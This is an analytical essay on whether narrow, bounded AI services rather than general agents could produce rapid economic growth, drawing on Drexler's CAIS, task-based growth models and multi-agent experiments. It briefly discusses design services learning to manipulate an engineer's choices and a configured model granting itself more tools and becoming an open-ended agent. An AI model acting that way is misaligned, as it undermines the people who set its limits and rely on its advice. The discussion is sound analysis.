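# Rapid economic growth from narrow, non-agentic AI services

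## Narrow AI services, agents and rates of growth

A narrow AI service is a computer system that does one defined kind of task, such as translating a document, and stops once it has delivered the result. Writing on very fast, AI-driven growth is usually about artificial workers that could do almost any job. It is unclear whether thousands of narrow services spread through an economy, none pursuing any goal beyond its task, could also make output grow much faster than the 2 percent or so a year that forecasters expect for the United States. If they did, the fast growth might continue for decades or stop once all the services were in place.

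### Services and agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler defined services as tasks that a system performs for a client, and added that they typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". An entry on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk, makes these bounds part of its definition of an AI service, and contrasts such a service with an AI that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. A service is narrow if its task is narrow, even if the system has broad knowledge. Drexler's example is translation. Each job ends once a text has been translated, but a very good translation system might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering.

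"Agent" is harder to define. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition. Of the two companies they quote, OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that they direct their own processes and use of tools. The oldest of the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) collected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* requires only that a thing sense its environment and act on it, which would include a thermostat. For questions about growth, a definition of intermediate breadth works best. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own intermediate actions. It is an open-ended agent if its task has no set endpoint.

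Some agents are also services under these definitions. The LessWrong entry counts reinforcement-learning agents (systems that learn by trial and reward) as services if their tasks come in finite episodes, and Drexler treats agents as one class of product that AI developers can supply. "Non-agentic" can therefore exclude every system that picks its own intermediate steps or, more loosely, only systems with open-ended goals. The claim about growth needs only the looser sense. The difference matters because some of the most valuable automation now on sale picks its own intermediate steps but has no open-ended goals.

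### Four properties that come apart

Scope is the range of tasks a system can do, from narrow to general. Agency means choosing intermediate steps towards a goal, and autonomy means running without a person approving each step. The fourth property is whether the system assists or automates. It assists if it makes a person more productive at a task, and automates if it removes the person from the task.

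People who write about AI policy often group scope, agency and autonomy together. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence (2026)* contrasts "tool AI", specialised systems that humans use, with "agentic AI", autonomous systems that make decisions on people's behalf, so choosing between them settles all three. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, describes one scenario in which narrow systems assist workers and another in which autonomous systems replace them. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) calls both ChatGPT and agentic AI "narrow" because neither can do everything a human can.

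People most easily confuse agency with autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish them using two imaginary systems. One can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background of an application, processing sums without supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The other has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user what to do next, which gives it more agency and less autonomy. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can choose how often a system must consult someone without changing its capabilities.

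Four familiar kinds of system show how the properties combine.

| System | Scope | Agency | Autonomy | Assists or automates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | One task, broad knowledge | None | High once someone submits a text | Either; a translator may revise the draft |
| Protein-structure prediction | One task | None | High within a single prediction | Automates the prediction, assists the biologist |
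| Self-driving taxi | One domain, driving | Yes, within a trip | High | Automates the driver's work |
| Coding agent, 2026 | Broad within software | Yes, over many steps | Depends on the settings | Either |

The protein case's entry in the last column depends on whether one counts tasks or occupations. AlphaFold, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* cites as an AI that has already sped up science, does the whole of one task while researchers do the rest of the job, so it automates a task and assists an occupation. The unit in growth models is mostly the task, and in some it is smaller. In the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a task such as contract review consists of many single reviews, and AI takes them over one by one, so at any date some contracts go through AI and others do not.

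A self-driving taxi is narrow but not merely assistive, since it can do very little except drive and leaves no work for a driver. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated several systems on scales from 0 to 5. They gave Waymo's self-driving cars a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with access to tools, a 3 for each. These scores are judgements and the exact figures are not reliable, but the order seems right because the car needs less supervision and can do fewer things. The car is also an agent, since it picks its own route and manoeuvres, but its task ends at the passenger's destination. Drexler would also describe the planning, perception and guidance inside the car as services that its components provide to one another.

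Coding agents are difficult to classify because they can be both agents and services. Given a bug report, a coding agent reads files, changes some code, runs the tests, and tries something else if they fail, stopping when the tests pass or the budget runs out. It is an agent because it chooses dozens of intermediate actions that nobody specified, but it is also a service because it delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. *Separating Capability from Permission (2026)*, a governance framework, ranks advanced coding agents as "senior operators", the fourth of its five capability levels, and keeps a separate scale for the autonomy that an organisation allows them. This separation seems right because the same software could fix one bug for a waiting developer or work through a company's backlog indefinitely, and whether it counts as a service depends largely on which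 task it is assigned.

However, a task's stated bounds may not constrain a system much. *An Economy of AI Agents (2025)*, a chapter for an economics handbook, uses an instruction that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023: make a million dollars on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction sets a budget, a deadline and a measurable result, but leaves almost every other decision to the system, including whom to trade with and on what terms. The definition of a service doesn't specify how much freedom a bounded task may allow, so anyone who wants the economic benefits of services without the hazards of agents has to specify it.

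### Output, productivity and the two kinds of gain

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. The Council of Economic Advisers traces it to three factors: the quantity of labour, the quantity of capital (machines, buildings, software), and total factor productivity, or TFP, which measures how much output an economy gets from given amounts of the other two. A production function is the rule that turns these into output. A standard version reads:

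Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Y is output, K capital, L labour and A TFP. The exponents show how much output responds to each input. With everything else fixed, ten percent more labour raises output by about 7 percent, ten percent more capital raises it by about 3 percent, and ten percent higher TFP raises it by ten percent. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the 0.7 value for labour. Rich countries already have a great deal of capital, so the Council attributes most of their growth to TFP.

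This formula does not include tasks. Economists who study automation model output as the result of many tasks, each of which either labour or capital can perform. Assistance increases what an hour of labour produces within a task, while automation has capital perform the task instead. Total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well tasks can replace one another. Suppose two tasks each take half of all spending, and AI makes the first unlimited and free while the amount of the second stays fixed. Output can then rise without limit if the elasticity is one, but it can at most double if the elasticity is 0.5, because every extra unit of the abundant task still needs some of the scarce one. Workers who move over from the automated task raise that limit but do not remove it. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, while acknowledging that published estimates fall on both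 sides of one.

How long fast growth lasts also depends on whether AI has a level effect, which raises output once, or a growth effect, which raises the rate at which output keeps growing. The Council of Economic Advisers tabulates forecasts of AI's effect on GDP, and nearly all of them are level effects. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 7 percent after ten years, for example, amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year for a decade and none afterwards. The most optimistic ten-year forecast in the table puts GDP as much as 45 percent higher, which is about 3.8 points of extra growth a year, again only for the decade. The table's last row comes from a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human task. In that model, 45 percent is the annual growth rate, so the economy would be about 41 times its original size after ten years.

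A large level effect spread over a decade looks just like faster growth until it runs out, so the two can be hard to tell apart during that decade. Faster research may also produce only a level effect. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but does not change its long-run growth rate.

### How fast is fast

Growth rates are easier to judge as doubling times.

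| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2 times the start |
| 6 percent | 12 years | 1.8 times |
| 15 percent | 5 years | 4 times |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 14 times |

Only the bottom row has an agreed name, "explosive growth". Erdil and Besiroglu define it as growth about ten times what is typical of today's advanced economies. Specifically, world output in a year must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that recovery from a disaster does not count. They take the threshold of 30 percent a year from Tom Davidson (2021). Others use the term more loosely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) describe it as growth significantly above recent historical trends, and the Council of Economic Advisers associates it with machines that could do all human tasks.

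"Rapid" is a more confusing term, because in the survey by Karger and colleagues it describes AI progress rather than economic growth. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists who assumed that scenario forecast GDP growth of 3.5 percent a year, which would double GDP in about 20 years, compared with baseline forecasts of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. Korinek and colleagues use "extreme" for a scenario in which US growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. That is half the threshold for explosive growth and more than four times the surveyed economists' forecast for the "rapid" scenario.

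Nobody in this literature sets a threshold for rapid economic growth. About 6 percent a year is a sensible starting point, since it is three times the US baseline and twice the roughly 3 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu give as the order of magnitude of long-run growth in the historical record. China grew quickly for decades, but it did so by catching up with technology that others already had.

### A variable that most models lack

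Agency hardly appears in the models behind these numbers. Korinek and colleagues build each production scenario from five paths over time: how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it on those tasks, how large the gain is per task, what share of its use automates rather than assists, and how many new tasks for humans arise per automated task. *GATE (2025)* links investment in AI to the wider economy through computing power, algorithms and automation. Erdil and Besiroglu's equations treat a "digital worker" as a unit of labour that money can buy, even though the term suggests an agent. What matters in the equations is the cost of getting one worker's output from a machine. A bundle of narrow services that produced the same output at the same cost would give the same growth.

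Some studies do include agency, but they don't isolate its effect. Sytsma's scenarios combine it with scope and the replacement of workers. Karger and colleagues list agency among five domains of AI progress and vary all five together, so their forecasts cannot measure what agency alone would add.

Agency could still affect growth by changing two of the models' inputs, the share of tasks that are automated and the cost of automating them. Some work may be impossible to divide into tasks that anyone can specify in advance, in which case only a system that works out the steps itself could automate it. Services may be able to do other work, but at a higher cost, because someone has to split up each job, pass results along and check them. If services can automate the same share of tasks as agents at about the same cost, the models give no reason to expect less growth from them. If they can't,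 and the elasticity of substitution is below one, even a modest set of remaining tasks can limit overall growth.

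## How many narrow services could do general work

Narrow services can produce as much growth as agents only if people can divide most valuable work into bounded tasks and cheaply combine the results. In his 2019 report, Drexler described a system meant to do that, which he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). In CAIS, general capability belongs to a large and growing collection of services, some of which develop new ones, and no single service has to be good at everything.

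### From a request to a result

Drexler described the parts of the system in different chapters, but they fit together in a clear order. A conversational service works out what the client wants and asks about anything unclear. Another service turns the answers into a specification that software can test. A planning service divides the job into tasks, and a matching mechanism finds a service for each one. Each service works within fixed limits on time, computing power and money, returns its result and stops. Other services check the results against the specification and combine them, and the client accepts the outcome or sends it back.

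Translation needs very little of this, because the whole job is one task. If developers train a translator to work well with little computing, any computing it spends on something other than translation counts against it. Developing the translator is a separate, bounded job for different systems. Drexler emphasized this separation. Developers can test a product at length before release if it does not change during use, and they can still improve the next version with data from every copy in use, as makers of self-driving cars do.

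Engineering design needs the full chain. Its central loop generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the specification and tries again. Finished designs go into a shared library for reuse. In practice, each step would involve many services, since designing a chip has little in common with designing an aircraft structure or a chemical synthesis. Drexler pointed out that human engineers already organise design work in roughly this way. A single all-purpose system would have to perform the same steps internally, where they would be harder to inspect.

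### Finding the right service

Drexler called his account of matching tasks to services "tiling task-space". Each possible task is a point in a space with many dimensions, such as the subject, the form of the output, the speed required and how serious a mistake would be. Each service is a tile covering the tasks it can do, and broader services are larger tiles. Gaps between tiles are tasks that no existing service can do.

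The same picture could work as an actual mechanism. Deep-learning systems already represent images, sentences and products as vectors (lists of numbers), arranged so that similar things have similar vectors. Drexler proposed training a system to represent tasks and services in one shared space. It would then compare the vector of a task, t, with the vector of each service, s, for instance by cosine similarity:

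similarity = (t · s) / (|t| × |s|)

The result is 1 if both vectors point in the same direction. With many dimensions, it is close to 0 for almost any two unrelated vectors. Suppose the task is to quickly mark the objects in a street scene for a car's safety system. A service trained on desert scenes would score fairly well, one trained on city streets would score better, and a translator would score near zero. The highest-scoring service gets the task. If the shared space is well trained, the score also predicts how well the service will perform.

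When no existing service is close enough to a task, a service that develops other services can adapt the nearest one or train a new one. Drexler pictured these developers as very large tiles that are slow and expensive on first use, since they need data and computing before they can return anything. In his picture, still broader research services would support them by searching for new network designs and training methods. The first client with such a task therefore waits longer and pays more, but the new service is then available to everyone with a similar task.

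Drexler offered the tiles mainly as a way to think about general capability, and more tentatively as a way to build it. His evidence that the matching could work at scale came from online shopping. One algorithm could find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. Errors matter less in shopping, though, because a shopper can ignore a poor suggestion, whereas a poor match in the middle of a long job passes bad input to every task that depends on it.

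### A replacement machine part

Suppose a bracket on a packaging line cracks, and the plant manager asks for a replacement by Friday for less than $900. The design stages in this invented example follow Drexler's.

| Stage | What the services do | What a person decides | Agent-like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting | Ask for photographs, the load and the history of the crack; write a specification | The manager confirms the specification | No |
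| Dividing | List the tasks (measure, design, test, buy) and give each a budget | Nothing, unless the budgets exceed $900 | Only if the coordinator revises the plan as results arrive |
| Matching | Find a service for each task; develop a missing one that predicts metal fatigue in this alloy | Whether the missing service is worth its cost | Partly; development involves trying several approaches |
| Designing | Generate and simulate hundreds of brackets; return the best three | Nothing | No; the scoring rule is fixed |
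| Checking | Test the three designs against the specification and safety rules | An engineer chooses one | No |
| Ordering | Compare suppliers, negotiate and buy | Any purchase above the limit or from a new supplier | Yes |
| Delivering | Combine the drawings, invoice and fitting instructions; store the design | A technician fits the bracket and reports whether it holds | No |

The engineer's choice matters because a specification rarely settles every trade-off. One bracket might cost $150 more than another but last twice as long. Drexler worried that services that give advice could learn to manipulate such choices, and he proposed a way for developers to avoid this. If they score a design service by the results it brings about, it can score higher by making the engineer more likely to accept its proposal. If they instead score it by how well the bracket would perform assuming the engineer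 accepts, persuading the engineer doesn't raise the score. He expected competition to encourage persuasion anyway, since suppliers profit from appealing advice whether or not it is good.

The ordering service is both an agent and a service, like a coding agent that fixes one bug. If one supplier has run out of steel, it tries another, and if delivery is delayed, it asks about faster shipping. But it has a price limit, a deadline and a list of approved suppliers, and it stops once the bracket has shipped.

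A small change to the request would remove that endpoint. If the manager asked the system to keep the packaging line running, it would have to watch for cracks, decide which spares to stock and perhaps redesign the line, with no set end to the work. The underlying services could be exactly the same, since the open-ended goal would come from the instruction and the coordinator that carries it out.

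### What the design takes for granted

The bracket job succeeds because five assumptions hold: the work can be divided into tasks, each handover has a clear form, a missing service is cheap to develop, coordination is itself a bounded task, and people set the goals.

The case for dividing work among narrow services is strongest where professions already divide it. A chemical company combines chemists, accountants and mechanical engineers, whose knowledge overlaps so little that they can train and work in parallel. Drexler also cited a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts specialised during training, although nobody had assigned them subjects. However, professions divide work where long practice has shown that it can be divided. The tasks that remain together in one person's job may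 be there because nobody has found an easy way to separate them.

Handovers are simple when they involve a drawing with measurements, and much harder when they involve a sense of what a customer will tolerate. Drexler answered that a task does not need a formal definition. Translators learn from examples what a good translation looks like, and he expected the same to be true of many other tasks. That seems right where examples are plentiful and someone can quickly recognise a good result. It is less convincing for work like choosing a research topic, where it may take years to see whether the choice was good.

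The argument depends most on its assumption about coordination. Drexler argued that the skills needed to manage a job across several fields overlap only slightly with the knowledge inside each field, so a coordinator can be another specialised service. If he is wrong, the coordinator would need nearly all the knowledge that its services use. It would then be a general system that uses narrow services, and the economy would depend on it.

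As for aims, Drexler reasoned that a system able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options, and that large strategic choices are seldom too urgent for people to make. He accepted that fast, tactical decisions, such as those in financial trading or missile defence, would favour direct control by AI. Most purchases of brackets are neither urgent nor strategic, and whether a person reviews each one depends mostly on how valuable their attention is.

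In 2019, the assumption that new services would be cheap to build looked doubtful, because each one often required collecting data and training a network. This assumption has since gained more support than any of the others, but because of a technology not anticipated in the report.

### One general model behind many services

A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler did not foresee how far this approach would go. He described generality as a challenge for AI systems rather than their normal state, and he found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, came out a month after his report. Later models could each translate, summarise, write code and answer questions about most subjects with one set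 of learned parameters.

Critics of the report argue that adapting one general model to many tasks changes the economics of automation. To use invented numbers, if automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and automation spreads slowly, starting with the most profitable work. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, one task still costs $1 trillion, but ten cost $1.009 trillion. Nearly all of the spending comes before the first task is automated, so many tasks could follow in a burst. A few firms would also supply the models that most services are built on, and a fault in one model could turn up in thousands of products.

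Some critics go further and see a trend towards unified systems. Copies of one model have the same training and knowledge, and they behave alike apart from their instructions. A million running copies may therefore be closer to one system than to the varied population of services in Drexler's model. But the copies start and stop with demand, and a copy that answers one bounded request is doing what a service does. Sharing parameters doesn't by itself make the copies pursue anything together, though it could make it easier for them to act together if someone gave them lasting memory and a common goal. The dispute therefore depends on how developers deploy the models as well as how they train them.

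Drexler accepted much of the criticism when he revisited his report in 2023. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could provide many. He conceded that this weakened his argument that a general system would be more complicated to build than a collection of services, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He also thought developers would probably build general agents. But he maintained that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a role with further training or instructions, and the adapted version can be cheaper and more reliable. He had become less attached to the flat arrangement in which any task may go to any service, and thought stable patterns of delegation were closer to the systems people were building.

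His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* focuses more on what people can do with AI models than on how many models there are. His term for this is "implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. The essay's template is the large human project, in which planning teams propose alternatives, decision-makers choose one, operating units carry out tasks with set scopes and budgets, and plans change as problems appear. AI systems could compete to propose plans, criticise each other's proposals and carry out the tasks, while people choose among the plans with AI advice.

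For questions about growth, implementation capacity is a better measure than the number of services. A plant gains little from a bracket designed in a minute if the order waits three weeks for approval. Drexler expects AI to get around many such obstacles by replacing whole processes instead of speeding up their parts. He says explicitly that the essay analyzes what would be possible under certain conditions and is not a forecast. It therefore supports the design as an option but doesn't show that anyone will adopt it.

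One general model, used through many bounded calls, still counts as a set of narrow services. Suppose that in one call the model receives only a bracket's specification, can use only a stress simulator, must return a pass or a fail with a safety margin, and keeps no memory afterwards. That call is a narrow service even if the same model is writing poetry for someone else at that moment. A narrow service can draw on broad knowledge, as Drexler's translation example shows, and Drexler defines services by what they deliver, leaving the implementation open.

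A system made narrow by configuration alone stays narrow only while the restrictions on its tools, memory and budget hold. If the model can grant itself more tools or start new calls without an overall limit, the calls can add up to an open-ended agent. Copies of one model are also poor independent checkers, since a copy may repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. Ten calls may therefore provide fewer than ten separate safeguards, but they can still complete ten tasks, and the growth models depend on the amount of work done.

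The objection therefore weakens Drexler's forecast of how AI would develop but supports the economic claim, because a new service that once needed its own training run may now need only instructions, some tools and test cases. But general models also remove one reason for dividing the work. When a single system can do the whole job, splitting it up is worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs the extra work of coordinating the parts.

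### When splitting a job beats using one system

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison. The researchers ran 260 configurations, each pairing one of nine language models with one of five designs, on six sets of tasks. In the simplest design, a single agent did everything. In the other four, several agents worked separately and pooled their answers, debated as equals, reported only to a central coordinator, or reported to a coordinator and also communicated directly with each other. The design with only a coordinator is the closest to Drexler's. The researchers gave all the designs the same tools and instructions and matched their total number of working rounds.

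| Tasks | Single agent | Central coordinator | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

The percentages are average success rates. Splitting the work nearly doubled success in financial analysis and roughly halved it in Minecraft. The average effect across all six sets was close to zero.

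Records of the runs suggest why. To analyse a merger, one agent could study news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations, all without waiting for the others. A single agent worked through the same sources in turn and covered them less thoroughly. In Minecraft, crafting a wall took three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone, and craft the wall. The coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe was available at once and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents then used up their limited budget on messages about a job that one agent could have finished alone.

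Whether a task splits into independent parts therefore matters more than how difficult it is. Kim and colleagues rated the financial and Minecraft tasks almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The multi-agent designs also needed about 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent for the same performance.

The researchers also found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45 percent of the tasks. When one agent already does well, others have less to improve, and coordinating them still takes work. If the pattern holds, better models will make splitting work among agents less worthwhile. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The statistical model behind the threshold picked the best design for 87 percent of the configurations held back for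 testing, but it explained only a little over a third of the variation in success rates, so it is more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting how well any of them will work.

Adding more agents doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents first improves performance, as they contribute different ideas and correct each other, then worsens it as they repeat or contradict one another. The best number depends on the type of task. In the system studied, token costs grew with the square of the number of agents. Costs need not rise this steeply in Drexler's design, because services that report only to a coordinator don't have to read each other's work.

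More recent evidence is less favourable to splitting work between agents. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested AI agents on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with a language model playing the customer in about 7,950 conversations. They compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model: an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database, and an adviser on company policy. They limited how much text the team could generate, basing the limit on how much the single agent used when it had none.

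The team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 44). The team did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In two combinations, the single agent was weak enough that the 45 percent rule predicted a benefit from teamwork, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without the limit on text, the team at best matched the single agent in these cases, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The main reason to expect the division of labour to help was that it might reduce wrongful changes to the database, but it did not measurably do so.

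This is strong evidence against the particular team but weaker evidence against composed systems in general. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, which state what information each command needs. Only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi had said in advance that they would repair such a fault and rerun the test, but they disclose that they did not do so for the full experiment. The failure bears directly on Drexler's assumption about handovers, since a coordinator without a proper description of its services will send them bad orders. The models were also mostly small, and in one case changing the model that played the customer turned a tie into a 10-point advantage for the team.

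Specialised components may do better than a general division of labour. Yang and Shi cite work by Kang and colleagues (2026), who gave an airline agent a checker that compared the agent's actions with the conversation. The checker raised the agent's score by 6 to 12 points on a measure that requires success in four repeated attempts. The test did not control for the extra computing the checker used, which may explain part of the gain. A checker with one well-defined job is much closer to Drexler's idea of a service than an adviser whose job is to think about policy.

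The strongest reason for having many services is that they can differ in what they know and can do. None of the comparisons between single agents and teams tests this, because each configuration used copies of one model. Dividing the work among copies added no new competence, whereas a protein-structure predictor or a stress simulator gives a language model an ability it lacks. The experiments also didn't compare agents with services that have no agency, so we can't use them to estimate how much output an economy would lose by doing without agents.

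Financial research divides well into separate services, but crafting, and probably most work in which each step depends on the last, goes better when one system does it from start to finish. Drexler allowed for this by treating the degree of integration as a matter of convenience. But a system that completes a long sequence of dependent steps, choosing each one in light of the last, is an agent, even when its task has a budget and a deadline. An efficient economy of services would therefore probably contain many bounded agents, and a rule that excluded them would force people to split the jobs that suffer most from being split.

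## How automated tasks raise output, and what holds output back

When a narrow service takes over a task, the economic gain depends on how much was being spent on that task and how well the other tasks can expand to match. For a small improvement to a minor task, the gain depends almost entirely on the spending, so a one-line formula is enough to estimate it. Once services do much of the work, that formula fails, and output depends mostly on the tasks that people still have to do.

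### Small savings

Suppose an economy spends $5 of every $100 of production costs on bookkeeping, and a new service makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper. The same output now costs $99. The spare dollar can buy more inputs, so the economy can produce about 1 percent more for the same money, which is 5 percent times 20 percent. Economists know this as Hulten's theorem, after Charles Hulten:

TFP gain ≈ affected tasks' share of total cost × average cost saving on those tasks

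Firms will also respond to the lower price by using slightly more bookkeeping and slightly less of other tasks. The theorem leaves this out because firms that had already chosen the cheapest mix of tasks gain almost nothing from changing it slightly. As long as the saving is small and markets are competitive, economists can estimate the gain in output without knowing the elasticity of substitution.

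Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a version of the theorem to estimate how much AI would add to productivity over ten years. He reasoned that if AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, its effect on the whole economy follows from the share of tasks it affects and the average saving. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, repeated the calculation with their own inputs.

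| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 19.9% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks where using AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour in those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Extra growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu's 19.9 percent comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who counted work as exposed if language models could greatly reduce the time it takes. Some exposed tasks aren't worth automating, because the AI system would cost more than the wages it saved. To account for this, he used a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated that US firms would profit from AI in only 23 percent of vision tasks at current costs. Multiplying 19.9 percent by 23 percent gives 4.6 percent of GDP.

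He estimated the labour saving by averaging two experiments. Customer-service workers with an AI assistant got 14 percent more done in their first month, and people doing writing tasks cut their time by 40 percent. The average is 27 percent. Labour is 57 percent of the cost, so the total cost of the affected tasks falls by about 15 percent. A 15 percent saving on 4.6 percent of GDP comes to 0.7 percent over the decade.

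Aghion and Bunel object to three of these inputs. They take exposure from a study that rated human abilities instead of tasks and found about 60 percent of US work exposed, though they acknowledge that this is not strictly a share of GDP. They also note that the 23 percent figure is based on AI never getting cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, about half of the vision tasks become profitable within ten years, and if they fall by 50 percent a year, about 80 percent do. Finally, they include a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left it out because the test task was so narrowly defined. The inputs they consider plausible give results from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, a range too wide for the formula to be very informative until the inputs are better known.

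The savings are the weakest input for judging automation, because all three experiments date from 2023 and measured workers doing tasks with the help of an AI tool. A service that did the whole task would save nearly all the labour, less its own running cost. But raising Acemoglu's 27 percent to 100 and changing nothing else gives a ten-year gain of only 2.6 percent, mainly because the affected tasks are such a small part of the economy.

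*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more broadly that Acemoglu's paper claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the most important channels, above all research. The estimate is easier to defend if it is read as covering only what AI adds by making today's tasks cheaper.

### When the change is large

Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, as critics also point out, but this hardly affects the dispute. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, an exact calculation gives a gain of 0.74 percent instead of 0.70 for Acemoglu's inputs, and 7.7 percent instead of 6.8 for Aghion and Bunel's. The theorem is badly wrong only when services do a large share of the work at almost no cost. If they did half of all tasks for free, the theorem would put the gain at 50 percent, while the exact figure in a simple model is 300 percent.

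An example with 100 workers shows where the 300 percent comes from. The workers divide their time evenly among ten equally important tasks, so each task gets ten workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of the ten tasks, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. Each reciprocal is 1/10, so output is 10.

If machines now do five of the tasks in unlimited amounts for free, those five reciprocals fall to zero, the average halves to 1/20, and output doubles to 20. Output cannot rise further, however good the machines are, while each remaining task has only ten workers. If the 50 workers whose tasks were automated move to the five remaining tasks, each of these gets 20 workers, and output doubles again to 40. The machines and the reassigned workers each contribute a factor of two to the fourfold gain.

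The same steps work for any elasticity s below one and any automated share f. Removing the automated tasks as a constraint multiplies output by (1 − f)^(s/(s−1)). Moving the workers multiplies the amount of each remaining task, and so output, by a further 1/(1 − f). Together:

output multiplies by (1 − f)^(1/(s−1))

| Share of tasks automated | s = 0.5, workers stay | s = 0.5, workers move | s = 0.3, workers stay | s = 0.3, workers move |
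|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Some estimates in this debate are strangely small because of what they assume about whether workers move. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider what would happen if AI did everything that software does now, infinitely well. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, and with an elasticity of 0.5 they find that GDP would rise by about 2 percent. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, GDP would rise by only 18 percent with an elasticity of 0.3. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, puts cognitive work at 30 percent of GDP and gets a rise of 42 percent, using a rule equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5.

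All these calculations assume that the rest of the economy stays the same, so accountants and lawyers whose tasks disappear produce nothing afterwards. If instead all the released resources could move into the remaining two-thirds of the economy and be as productive as those already there, the 18 percent would become about 78 percent. The actual figure would fall somewhere in between, since a tax lawyer can't become an electrician overnight and might never become a good one. Over a decade or two, though, much of the shift happens as workers retire and new entrants choose other occupations, so the figures that allow for movement are a better guide to the long run.

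### Why the growth stops

A fourfold rise in output over 20 years is growth of about 7 percent a year, and a hundredfold rise is about 26 percent. So on these assumptions, automating half of all tasks would be enough for rapid growth, and automating 90 percent would come close to the threshold for explosive growth. But these are one-time increases in the level of output. By year 21, the automated tasks are already free and unlimited, and every worker is already busy with the remaining ones. If services take over no further tasks, output stops growing unless people get better at the remaining tasks or something else improves.

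To keep output growing at a steady rate, AI services have to keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, each halving of the remaining tasks quadruples output, so going from 98 to 99 percent automation multiplies output by as much as going from zero to half. The last few tasks therefore matter a great deal, and every worker and nearly all the spending are concentrated on them. Jones and Tonetti call these bottleneck tasks "weak links".

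Hulten's theorem still holds for each small step, provided one updates the cost shares. At the start, a service that automates one task in a thousand removes a thousandth of total cost. Once machines do 90 percent of tasks for free, that task accounts for a hundredth of total cost, and automating it raises output by about 2 percent instead of 0.2 percent. The incentive to build the service also grows, since people now spend a much larger share of their income on that task.

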